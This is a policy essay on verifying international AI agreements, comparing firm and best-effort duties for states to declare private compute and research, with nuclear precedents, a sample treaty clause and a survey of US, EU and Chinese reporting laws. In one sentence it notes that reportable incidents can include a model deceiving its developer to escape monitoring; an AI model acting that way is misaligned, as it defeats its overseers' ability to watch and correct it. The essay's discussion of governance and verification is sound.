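A legislature can give its government the right to ask private developers for information. Such a law would be easier to justify for AI compute than for private nuclear research, since it would apply to a small number of large, well-known companies and provide information about most of the field.

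*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes such laws. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Each country would ban the largest training runs and report medium-sized ones in advance, including those by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Each would also pass any laws it needed to punish forbidden research. The paper cites the American legislation that followed the chemical weapons and ozone treaties as precedent for restricting private industry.

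A supporter of the lighter duty could answer that buildings are easier to regulate than ideas. Scher and colleagues give the American example of the "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech.

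A duty to describe research in confidence to one's own government is much milder than a ban on publishing, but a company could still challenge it in court, and the government might not know for years how far its authority went. A lack of authority is therefore a decent reason for a lighter duty on research, but a poor one for a lighter duty on large data centres, whose owners already have to deal with planning offices and power companies.

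### An easier promise

Legislators can approve a best-effort duty without first voting on new powers over industry. Once the treaty is in force, one dishonest company won't put the country in breach.

For the same reasons, however, the other party will value the promise less. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for monitoring because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. A best-effort duty is stricter than a voluntary scheme because the state has to look. But China would struggle to tell whether a company had defied the US government or the government had not pressed it very hard.

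Supporters could reply that a first agreement need not be free of gaps. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other in advance without capping them. An incomplete list would still make an unpleasant surprise less likely. Even Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency measures.

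Negotiators can also make an agreement easier to accept by having it cover less. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests but banned all others outright.

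An AI agreement could do the same by requiring reports only on the largest clusters. An agreement with a firm duty to report on a few dozen sites might be easier to ratify than one with a best-effort duty to report on every company in the country, and the other party would know exactly what the reports had to cover.

### Secrets and the thin report

Companies have good reason to fear these declarations. An AI developer's training methods and the numbers that make up its finished models are among its most valuable property, and a rival could copy either. According to an article in Lawfare, competition between companies, as well as between states, limits what they are willing to reveal.

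But a need for secrecy bears on what a report should contain, and a state can still have a firm duty to file a very short one. The nuclear rules on equipment makers already work this way.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between declaring who owns compute and declaring how it is used. In their design, a declaration of use would contain a laboratory's core secrets, so a verifying body could check it only through technology that keeps the contents hidden. A declaration of ownership mostly gives the location and size of data centres. An enemy could use that information to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite the same risk.

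The Lawfare article is optimistic about the hidden checks, in which a company with the right cryptography can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to an outsider who never sees the data. Daley is more cautious, because even narrow answers can reveal more together than they do separately. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The recipient could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

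Daley also describes a loop in which a state that fears spying supplies less data, leaving the other side less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Under the lighter duty, a government could set off this loop by letting its companies keep quiet about their secrets.

Research is the harder case, because a one-line description of AI research can reveal the idea. A rival would learn very little about how to build the lasers from the description "lasers for enriching uranium", but an AI company that had found a way to skip an expensive stage of training could lose much of its advantage by naming the stage. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to describe their research vaguely under either duty.

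### How much a declaration would miss

A simple calculation shows why the private share matters so much. Suppose a share *s* of the activity is private, and the state's efforts find and report a fraction *c* of it. Suppose also that the state reports everything under its firm duty. Then:

declared share = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *c*

The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Private share (*s*) | Fraction of private activity reported (*c*) | Declared share |
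|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

If only 5 percent of the activity is private, the state reports 95 percent of it without asking any companies. If 90 percent is private, the same effort that produced a nearly complete declaration in the first case leaves out more than a third of the activity. To report 95 percent again, the state would have to find about 94 percent of the private activity.

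States don't meet their firm duties perfectly either. If a state reports only 90 percent of its own activity and 60 percent of private activity, the declared share drops to about 89 percent when 5 percent of all activity is private, and to 63 percent when 90 percent is. The second figure drops very little because the firm duty then covers only 10 percent of activity.

These figures also overstate the declaration's value, because they give every missing entry the same weight. A verifying body can't assume that the missing third resembles the rest. Some companies stay silent because they have the most to protect, and those are likely to be the ones with the most advanced work. A company breaking the law has an even stronger reason to stay silent. A government may also be lenient with a company it regards as a national champion. Some omissions will be innocent, such as that of a small firm that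 never read the ministry's letter, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Industry concentration makes this worse. Suppose a country has 20 private AI companies, and one of them owns half of the private compute. If that company refuses to report and the other 19 report in full, 95 percent of the companies have reported, but the declaration covers only half of the private compute. If private companies hold 90 percent of the country's compute and the state declares the other 10 percent, the declaration covers 55 percent of the total.

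A government couldn't claim not to know about a company that size. It could list the company's data centres itself and estimate their capacity from their power supply, so it might be able to give a rough figure for compute instead of leaving a blank. It would have very little basis for estimating the company's research.

### Finding an undeclared data centre

The nuclear negotiators could tolerate a missed laboratory partly because the Agency had other chances to notice it. For AI compute, the record of chip sales is probably the best substitute for those chances. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips, and proposes a registry in which owners record each chip's location and every sale. If a supplier's records showed 40,000 chips going to a company but the state's declaration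 listed only 25,000 there, the verifying body could ask about the other 15,000.

The records are weaker for chips already in circulation. Scher and Thiergart say there are millions of these chips and know of no central system that has tracked them. A chip that was resold twice, or smuggled across a border, might be in a building that neither the manufacturer nor the government knows about.

Satellite images, power records and intelligence can help find a data centre, and how well they work depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably still fairly easy. They aren't sure about those with 1,000, and they expect serious difficulty below 100.

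Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for data centres. They think it might work above roughly 50,000 chips, but they would not make an agreement depend mainly on it, because a country could hide AI chips among ordinary computers or build in secret. A developer could also spread one training run across many smaller, inconspicuous sites. They are probably more pessimistic partly because they have in mind a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

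Most of the gaps under a best-effort duty would be easier to find than a deliberately hidden project. A company that merely ignored a ministry's letter has not disguised its cooling towers, and its own government can look up the chip sales, interview the technicians who built the site and, if necessary, send the police. Independent sources are therefore fairly good at exposing companies that a government neglected to ask, but much worse at exposing a project it is helping to hide.

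Finding the building also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden data centres from hidden work in declared ones, and point out that a cheat will choose whichever is less likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of spotting a secret data centre but a 20 percent chance of spotting a secret training run in a declared one, they would have a 20 percent chance of catching a careful cheat. The verifying body needs records or devices inside the data centre to check how its computers are used, and it needs the operator's cooperation for both.

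Verification may get easier. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. So for large compute, it is at least plausible that other sources will fill the gaps in developers' declarations.

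### Finding undeclared research

It is much less plausible for research. An algorithm takes up almost no space, needs no special building and can be emailed abroad. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large research effort with many people and chips, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach to AI without being noticed.

Missed research also makes missed compute harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. They think a run of the first size is fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about the second. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language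 models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

Analysts can learn some things from public sources, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA does this. The agency's software searches twice a day for news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts related to the nuclear fuel cycle. It tags each item by country and facility, and an analyst responsible for that country keeps or discards it. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar public database for AI, adding patents and shipping records, without needing permission from any government or company.

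Such a database would work best for research that companies publish, and they seem to publish less than they used to. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees of frontier companies to help re-establish a norm of sharing technical information, including how computing, data and model design affect what a model can do. It argues that rivals in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-wide figures already. If so, companies could share those figures fairly safely, but they would still keep secret any discovery that no rival has made.

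That leaves reports from the people involved. Scher and colleagues propose cancelling any contract that stops employees from reporting violations, forbidding retaliation, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues like whistleblower programmes because governments could set them up quickly, but note that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

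Large projects are more likely to have an insider who reports them. Suppose each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting a project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 99 percent for a 500-person project and about 5 percent for a five-person project.

Some insiders already want outside checks. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major developers made the request. But signing a public letter is a much smaller step than exposing an employer's secret project to a foreign inspector.

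Automation could make research harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will know about each project, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. But thousands of agents running experiments use a lot of computing power and leave records in a data centre, so some research that used to be invisible might show up as chip use.

A government looking for AI research has a manageable number of people to ask. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. A ministry could contact their employers every year. But an important idea could also come from one of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, or from someone who attends none of them.

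### When one government can command its companies

A best-effort duty asks each state to do what is reasonable in its own circumstances, so two states can comply equally well and declare very different shares of their activity. Suppose 90 percent of the activity in each country is private, and both governments declare all of the rest. One government can order any company to answer within a week, and it reports 95 percent of private activity. The other depends on companies' goodwill and reports 60 percent. Both have met the duty, though the first has declared about 96 percent of all its activity and the second 64 percent.

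The more forthcoming government would probably not tolerate this for long. It might decide that the other side was using its constitution as an excuse, and start making less effort itself. It could partly defend this under the legal standard, because a state can always argue about what was reasonable.

China's reports on private AI developers may be no more complete than those of the United States. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply even national law consistently. A government that can order a company to report can also order it to withhold information, so a detailed declaration from such a government would not by itself be strong evidence that nothing was left out.

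The essay also offers an encouraging precedent from China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. It presents this arrangement as a useful model for technical checks without full regulatory independence.

A firm duty would make any shortfall visible, because both governments would owe the same list and the one that delivered less would be in breach. It would not make the two governments equally powerful, though. It also works only if both can produce the list, which is another reason to limit it to things as conspicuous as large clusters.

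### What existing proposals ask of companies

Researchers who design AI agreements differ widely on how much control a government has over its companies. The table sets out their assumptions.

| Proposal | Who would report | What brings companies in |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Organizations that own or use large amounts of compute | The state constrains private companies as part of the agreement |
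| Scher and Thiergart | Countries, with a registry for chip owners | Governments already play a major role in AI development |
| Scher and colleagues | Countries, for any cluster above a small size and for medium-sized training runs | National laws and monitoring |
| Daley | Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters | National law |
| Krawec, on voluntary reports | Developers | Their own consent, with some outside pressure |
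| Krawec, on hardware inventories | Developers or data-centre operators | An authority that can compel them |

None of the designs that try to account for all large-scale compute relies on a state's best efforts. Baker and colleagues would require companies to declare, because an agreement meant to account for every large use of compute fails if a large user can opt out. They would also give governments an incentive to police their own territory. A host government should normally spot a company's violation before a foreign verifier does, so others could treat it as complicit if it fails to report one.

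Scher and Thiergart assume state-involved projects and political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale. If frontier development moved into state projects, most of it would become state-linked and the choice between the two duties would matter less. But while private companies run the leading projects, the government needs a way to get their information, and Scher and Thiergart leave most of that to domestic law.

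The draft by Scher and colleagues does contain a best-effort clause, but like the nuclear negotiators, they softened the duty only where they thought little would go undetected. Countries would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. For smaller holdings, they would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice if someone was assembling a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it, because they expected few loose chips to remain and thought whistleblowers would help find any new clusters.

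Under a voluntary IAEA scheme, states send extra information, such as shipping routes or more frequent reports. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly publish details of incidents, outside audits and safety tests, and notes that the threat of legislation might encourage them. She rates this as moderately feasible because it depends on companies' consent. Hardware inventories would be more useful for checking compute, but she rates their feasibility as low because no authority exists that could demand them.

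The newest proposal is the closest to what the two governments might discuss. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, describes ways to turn AI safety commitments into specific claims that another country can check. The researchers think acceptable arrangements will require more testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry practitioners. The proposal therefore treats companies as participants whose help the governments need, which is realistic for a first step but leaves open what happens if a company declines.

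### Why uranium is a poor guide to chips

Krawec reports that critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states all differ from the nuclear case. She cites, for example, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. She responds by judging 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time rather than the institution as a whole. But of the three tools she discusses in detail, the most feasible needs nothing from companies and the least feasible needs the most, which lends some support to the critics' point about enforcement.

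Daley has a different objection. Some nuclear agreements worked because the two sides accepted rough equality and knew that each could destroy the other. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to tell its rival what it is building. It might sign an agreement with the lighter duty, but mainly because it could comply without revealing much.

The comparison has a further weakness for Article 2.b in particular. Someone still needs uranium to make a bomb, whatever a private laboratory learns about enrichment, and the rules on uranium remain firm. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a missed discovery can reduce how many a developer needs and so make chips a much weaker backstop.

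### A firm duty for chips and a lighter one for research

These arguments point towards a firm duty to declare large compute and a best-effort duty to declare private research. Large clusters have few owners, stay in one place and leave traces in sales and power records, so a state that promises to list them can keep its promise. Research has none of these features, which makes it harder for a government to find out about.

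Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that helps explain the difference. Missile silos are easy to verify because they are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter is harder to verify because it may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it sits in a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two. AI research seems closer to the fermenter, because harmless and important work are mixed on the same laptops.

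Nuclear research that uses uranium falls under the firm rules even when it is private, which suggests a better approach for AI than separating compute from research. An AI agreement could require states to report all large-scale computing, including the chips that companies use for experiments, and require only best efforts to describe private research. The other party would then learn, for example, that a company had spent a third of its computing on research, but not necessarily what the research was about.

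Critics can fairly say that the split is lenient on research, the most important part. Scher and colleagues want firm controls on research because limits on chips will not work for long if algorithms keep improving. They are probably right about a treaty meant to stop progress, since one missed discovery could defeat it. An agreement meant only to give warning can still work with more gaps, as long as governments don't mistake a short list of research projects for evidence that little research is happening.

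The split also gives developers an incentive to stay just below the size at which the firm duty applies. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by counting together all the chips that one company operates as a unit, even in several buildings, as Baker and colleagues do in their definition of a cluster. Negotiators would also need to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

### A sample clause

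The following draft puts the split into treaty language. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

> 1. Each Party shall provide to the verifying body, every six months, a list of all AI computing clusters on its territory with a capacity of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, whoever owns them. The list shall give each cluster's location, owner, capacity and main users, and the shares of its capacity used for training, other research and running finished models. Chips that one owner or user operates together count as one cluster.
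>
> 2. Each Party shall make every reasonable effort to provide, once a year, a general description of private research on its territory that aims to substantially reduce the computing power needed to train general-purpose AI models. It shall provide a description of any such research that it funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that anyone carries out on its behalf.
>
> 3. With each report under paragraph 2, the Party shall state whom it asked, who refused to answer and which other sources it searched.
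>
> 4. A Party that learns of an omission shall correct it within 30 days.

The threshold is 10,000 because Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence services can probably find data centres of about that size, which would give each side some way to check the other's list. Paragraph 3 adds the record of effort that the nuclear forms lack.

Suppose Corvane, the largest developer in the imaginary country of Halvia, refuses to tell the government anything about its private work. Corvane owns 200,000 of Halvia's 320,000 AI chips and uses 190,000 of them for that work. If the whole agreement required only best efforts, Halvia could ask repeatedly, report the refusal and remain in compliance. If the government then left those 190,000 chips out of its declaration, the declaration would cover 41 percent of the country's total.

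Under paragraph 1, Halvia must list the whole cluster. It can get the location and owner from its own files, and chip suppliers' records should give it a good idea of the capacity. But only Corvane knows how much of that capacity went to training and how much to other research, so Halvia will be in breach until it makes Corvane disclose the split. The other party can then make a specific complaint or hold back its own list, and the two governments don't have to argue about how hard Halvia's ministers tried.

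The second case is Halvia's start-up, which rents 3,000 chips abroad. Its researchers discover how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. Paragraph 1 doesn't apply, because there are too few chips and they are in another country. The ministry sends its annual questionnaire, and the company replies that it develops software for business customers. It has published nothing, and none of its employees has complained. Halvia reports that it asked the company, and this is enough to meet its duty under paragraph 2.

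If an employee later tells the ministry about the discovery, Halvia has 30 days to add it to the declaration. Until then the other party doesn't know about the discovery, and a training run that once needed 20,000 chips can be done with 2,000, in a cluster too small for Halvia to list. The parties could lower the threshold to 1,000, but they would then rely on declarations of clusters that neither side could be confident of finding on its own.

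## What power a state would need over AI firms

Under the sample clause, Halvia would have to report how Corvane divides its chips between training and other work. Only Corvane knows this, so the government would need a legal power to make the company disclose it and some way to detect whether the company lied.

Few governments have this power today. Under most AI laws in force or before legislatures, developers report on safety. A developer could comply fully with most of these laws without telling anyone how many chips it has or where they are.

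### Six tasks

A government that has to declare private AI work must find the firms, make them answer, check their answers, punish false ones, protect their secrets and reach the computing they use abroad. How much power it needs for each task depends on what it has promised. The table's last column covers an inspected duty, meaning a firm duty to report and a promise to let a verifying body's inspectors check the report on site.

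| Task | Best-effort duty | Firm duty | Inspected duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the firm | A reasonable search of public sources and government files | Enough records to list everything above the threshold | The same records, and a duty to follow up inspectors' leads |
| Make it answer | Requests and reminders, then perhaps a short law if firms refuse | A law that requires an answer | A law that also requires firms to admit inspectors |
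| Check the answer | Comparison with what the government already holds | Power to examine a firm's records or send an auditor | Access for foreign inspectors to sites, records and staff |
| Punish a false answer | Helpful, but the state can comply without it | Penalties large enough to matter to a rich company | The same penalties, including for obstructing inspectors |
| Protect secrets | A promise of confidentiality, so that firms are willing to reply | A confidentiality law with an exception for the verifying body | That law, plus managed access and rules that bind the inspectors |
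| Reach computing used abroad | Questions to the firm's head office | Power to demand records about rented machines, if the agreement covers them | The host country's consent to a visit |

A law that keeps companies' answers confidential would need an exception for declarations. A company will want its answers kept inside one ministry, but a declaration sends some of them to a foreign government or an international agency. Without the exception, officials could learn everything the agreement required and still be legally unable to declare it.

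A government can order a company's head office to hand over its contracts for computing rented abroad, but the country hosting the machines may object. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval.

### What American officials can ask

The United States once came close to having its own compute declarations. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests.

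The order covered clusters only if they could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s, ten times the threshold in the sample clause. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

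In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing their most capable models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had put innovation first. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that it imposed no licensing requirement. Lawfare reports that the administration cut the period of government access from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the signed version.

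Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

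Officials who review a model this way learn a lot about what it can do but, as far as outsiders can tell, very little about the developer's chips. The administration had still not published the framework in October, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An article in Just Security makes the more basic objection that a voluntary regime cannot bind a developer that prefers to stay out. A company that never plans to release a model has even less reason to submit it for review.

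Six companies have also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord on outside audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. Two weeks before the companies signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had warned the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

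California and New York have gone further. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

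Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an incident under the two laws can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Knowing about such incidents is useful, but neither law requires a list of data centres.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can ask a wider range of questions. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies about their AI investments and partnerships. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that the agency may demand reports just to check that a company is obeying the law.

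An FTC order could therefore probably require Corvane's American equivalent to explain how it uses its chips. But the FTC chooses when to ask, its mandate is commerce, and it has to protect the trade secrets it receives. Congress would need to give somebody a duty to ask every six months and permission to pass the answers on.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in the year, could displace three state laws on frontier developers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026).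 In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought this was enough to make the draft harmful on balance.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed public text. Its July version would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to register before building or running a frontier model. Registration would cover the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The developer would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and send a summary of the risks from its internal models about every three months.

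Registration would be a good way to find the firms, but it would be less useful for a compute declaration, because firms have to give the addresses of their offices and not of their data centres. A start-up that had trained a frontier model for less than $1 billion would not have to register, though it would still have to report incidents.

The bill is stronger on checking. Developers would have to give outside auditors timely access to records, staff and systems. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organization. It would report to the government and the company simultaneously, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on what it was allowed to see. An international agreement could also require auditors to disclose such limits, since a report that a company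 had closed off half a data centre would be useful evidence.

Most reporting violations could carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, but a company that failed to register or lied on the form would pay $10,000 a day. That is $3.65 million a year, about a thousandth of the minimum annual AI spending that would place a developer in the very largest category.

The bill's threshold is also a problem, because the regulator could raise the figure of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about a ninth of the computing. The bill would not cover the new model, and the regulator could not extend it to do so.

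Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations for testing. A developer that needs approval has a strong reason to answer questions, but only about models it wants to release.

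The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the powers a state would need for a duty backed by inspection. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or how much went into developing them. Enforcing a limit on computing would require knowing how much a company used, so the draft implies regular compute figures even if it does not set out to collect them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, which would take effect almost at once. Most other measures would take 18 months.

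Two other proposals concern research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track the extent to which AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Either proposal might help the government describe private research in general terms, but neither targets the secret efficiency gains that a compute declaration would miss.

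It is hard to say whether any of this will pass. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the week FRONTIER was introduced, praised the bill's development from a draft in only seven weeks. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Europe and China

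The European Union already has most of the powers that American legislators are debating. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. California's threshold is ten times as high. The developer must also keep technical documents that include the computing used and the training time, and the Commission can demand these documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.

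These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. A company that breaks the rules, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

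The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese developers, wherever it did the training. It therefore mostly does not cover models that a developer keeps for its own research or offers only elsewhere. It also does not apply to military systems. The Commission would learn that a company had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one model, but not that it owned four other clusters. Because the Commission would hold this information, a member state that signed an AI agreement by itself would have to request it. The EU could address this by joining the agreement, much as EURATOM takes part in nuclear safeguards.

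Since August 2023, China has required companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. If officials inspect a company, it must cooperate and explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. The rules exempt companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so they also do not cover purely internal research.

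In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Until a final list takes effect, anyone exporting them must register first, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The government will therefore learn which companies are sending restricted models or cluster technology abroad, and where. According to AsiaOne, the draft does not cover foreign users who reach a model through a website or programming interface, and it exempts technology that is already public. It also does not cover a company that operates only inside China.

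The Chinese government has less formal ways to find out about such a company, including through party committees and state shareholdings, which also make it harder to say which firms are private. These may well produce better information than a filing form. But a foreign government cannot read the rules for an informal request, such as a phone call from a party official, so it would have less reason to trust a declaration that depended on one.

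### Records that other offices already hold

A government can learn a good deal about AI firms from laws unrelated to AI. The table lists the main sources.

| Source | What a government can learn | Which firms it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | The number and type of chips, the first buyer and the delivery address | Buyers of resold or smuggled chips, and firms that design their own, unless the factory reports too |
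| Cloud providers' records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Firms that own their machines, and customers hiding behind a reseller |
| Export licences | The buyer, the destination and the stated use | Firms that buy at home or need no licence |
| Grid connections and building permits | A site's location, owner and maximum power | Small sites, sites with their own generators, and most tenants |
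| Public procurement | Whatever the contract requires the supplier to reveal | Firms that do not sell to the government |
| State shareholdings | Board papers, if the shares carry that right | Every firm in which the state has no stake |
| Stock-market disclosures | Capital spending, large contracts and serious incidents | Unlisted firms, and anything too small to matter to investors |

Chip sales look like the best of these, but a current scandal shows their limits. In hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether a customer, Megaspeed, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. According to Hashim and colleagues, Sen. Elizabeth Warren also challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Whoever is right, a seller has little commercial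 reason to ask where its chips go after the first sale. A verifying body that relied on sales records would want the power to visit buyers and count their chips.

Cloud records would show who is using the chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a powerful model, but this rule was also unfinished when Biden left office. Under the rule, the government would have learned about foreign start-ups renting American machines, but not about American developers using their own.

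Export controls are better for stopping a company's activities than for learning about them. In June the Commerce Department used them to take Anthropic's models out of public use, without a new statute. The Office of Rep. Lieu, promoting a bill that would require shutdown mechanisms, complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law". An official could attach reporting conditions to an export licence, but a company with no plans to export would not apply for one.

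Grid records reveal large sites early, because a developer has to ask for power long before the chips arrive. Texas's 2025 law on large electricity users, however, applies only from 75 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 megawatts, counting servers and cooling, so a site could hold more than 50,000 before coming under the law. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a site below the threshold could have even more computing power. The local utility would still know about such a site, but someone would have to ask it.

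A government with contracts to offer can require AI firms to answer almost any question as a condition. But it loses that source of information if it presses a firm too hard and then cancels the contract. The Hill reported that Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after talks over the Pentagon's use of the company's models collapsed early in 2026.

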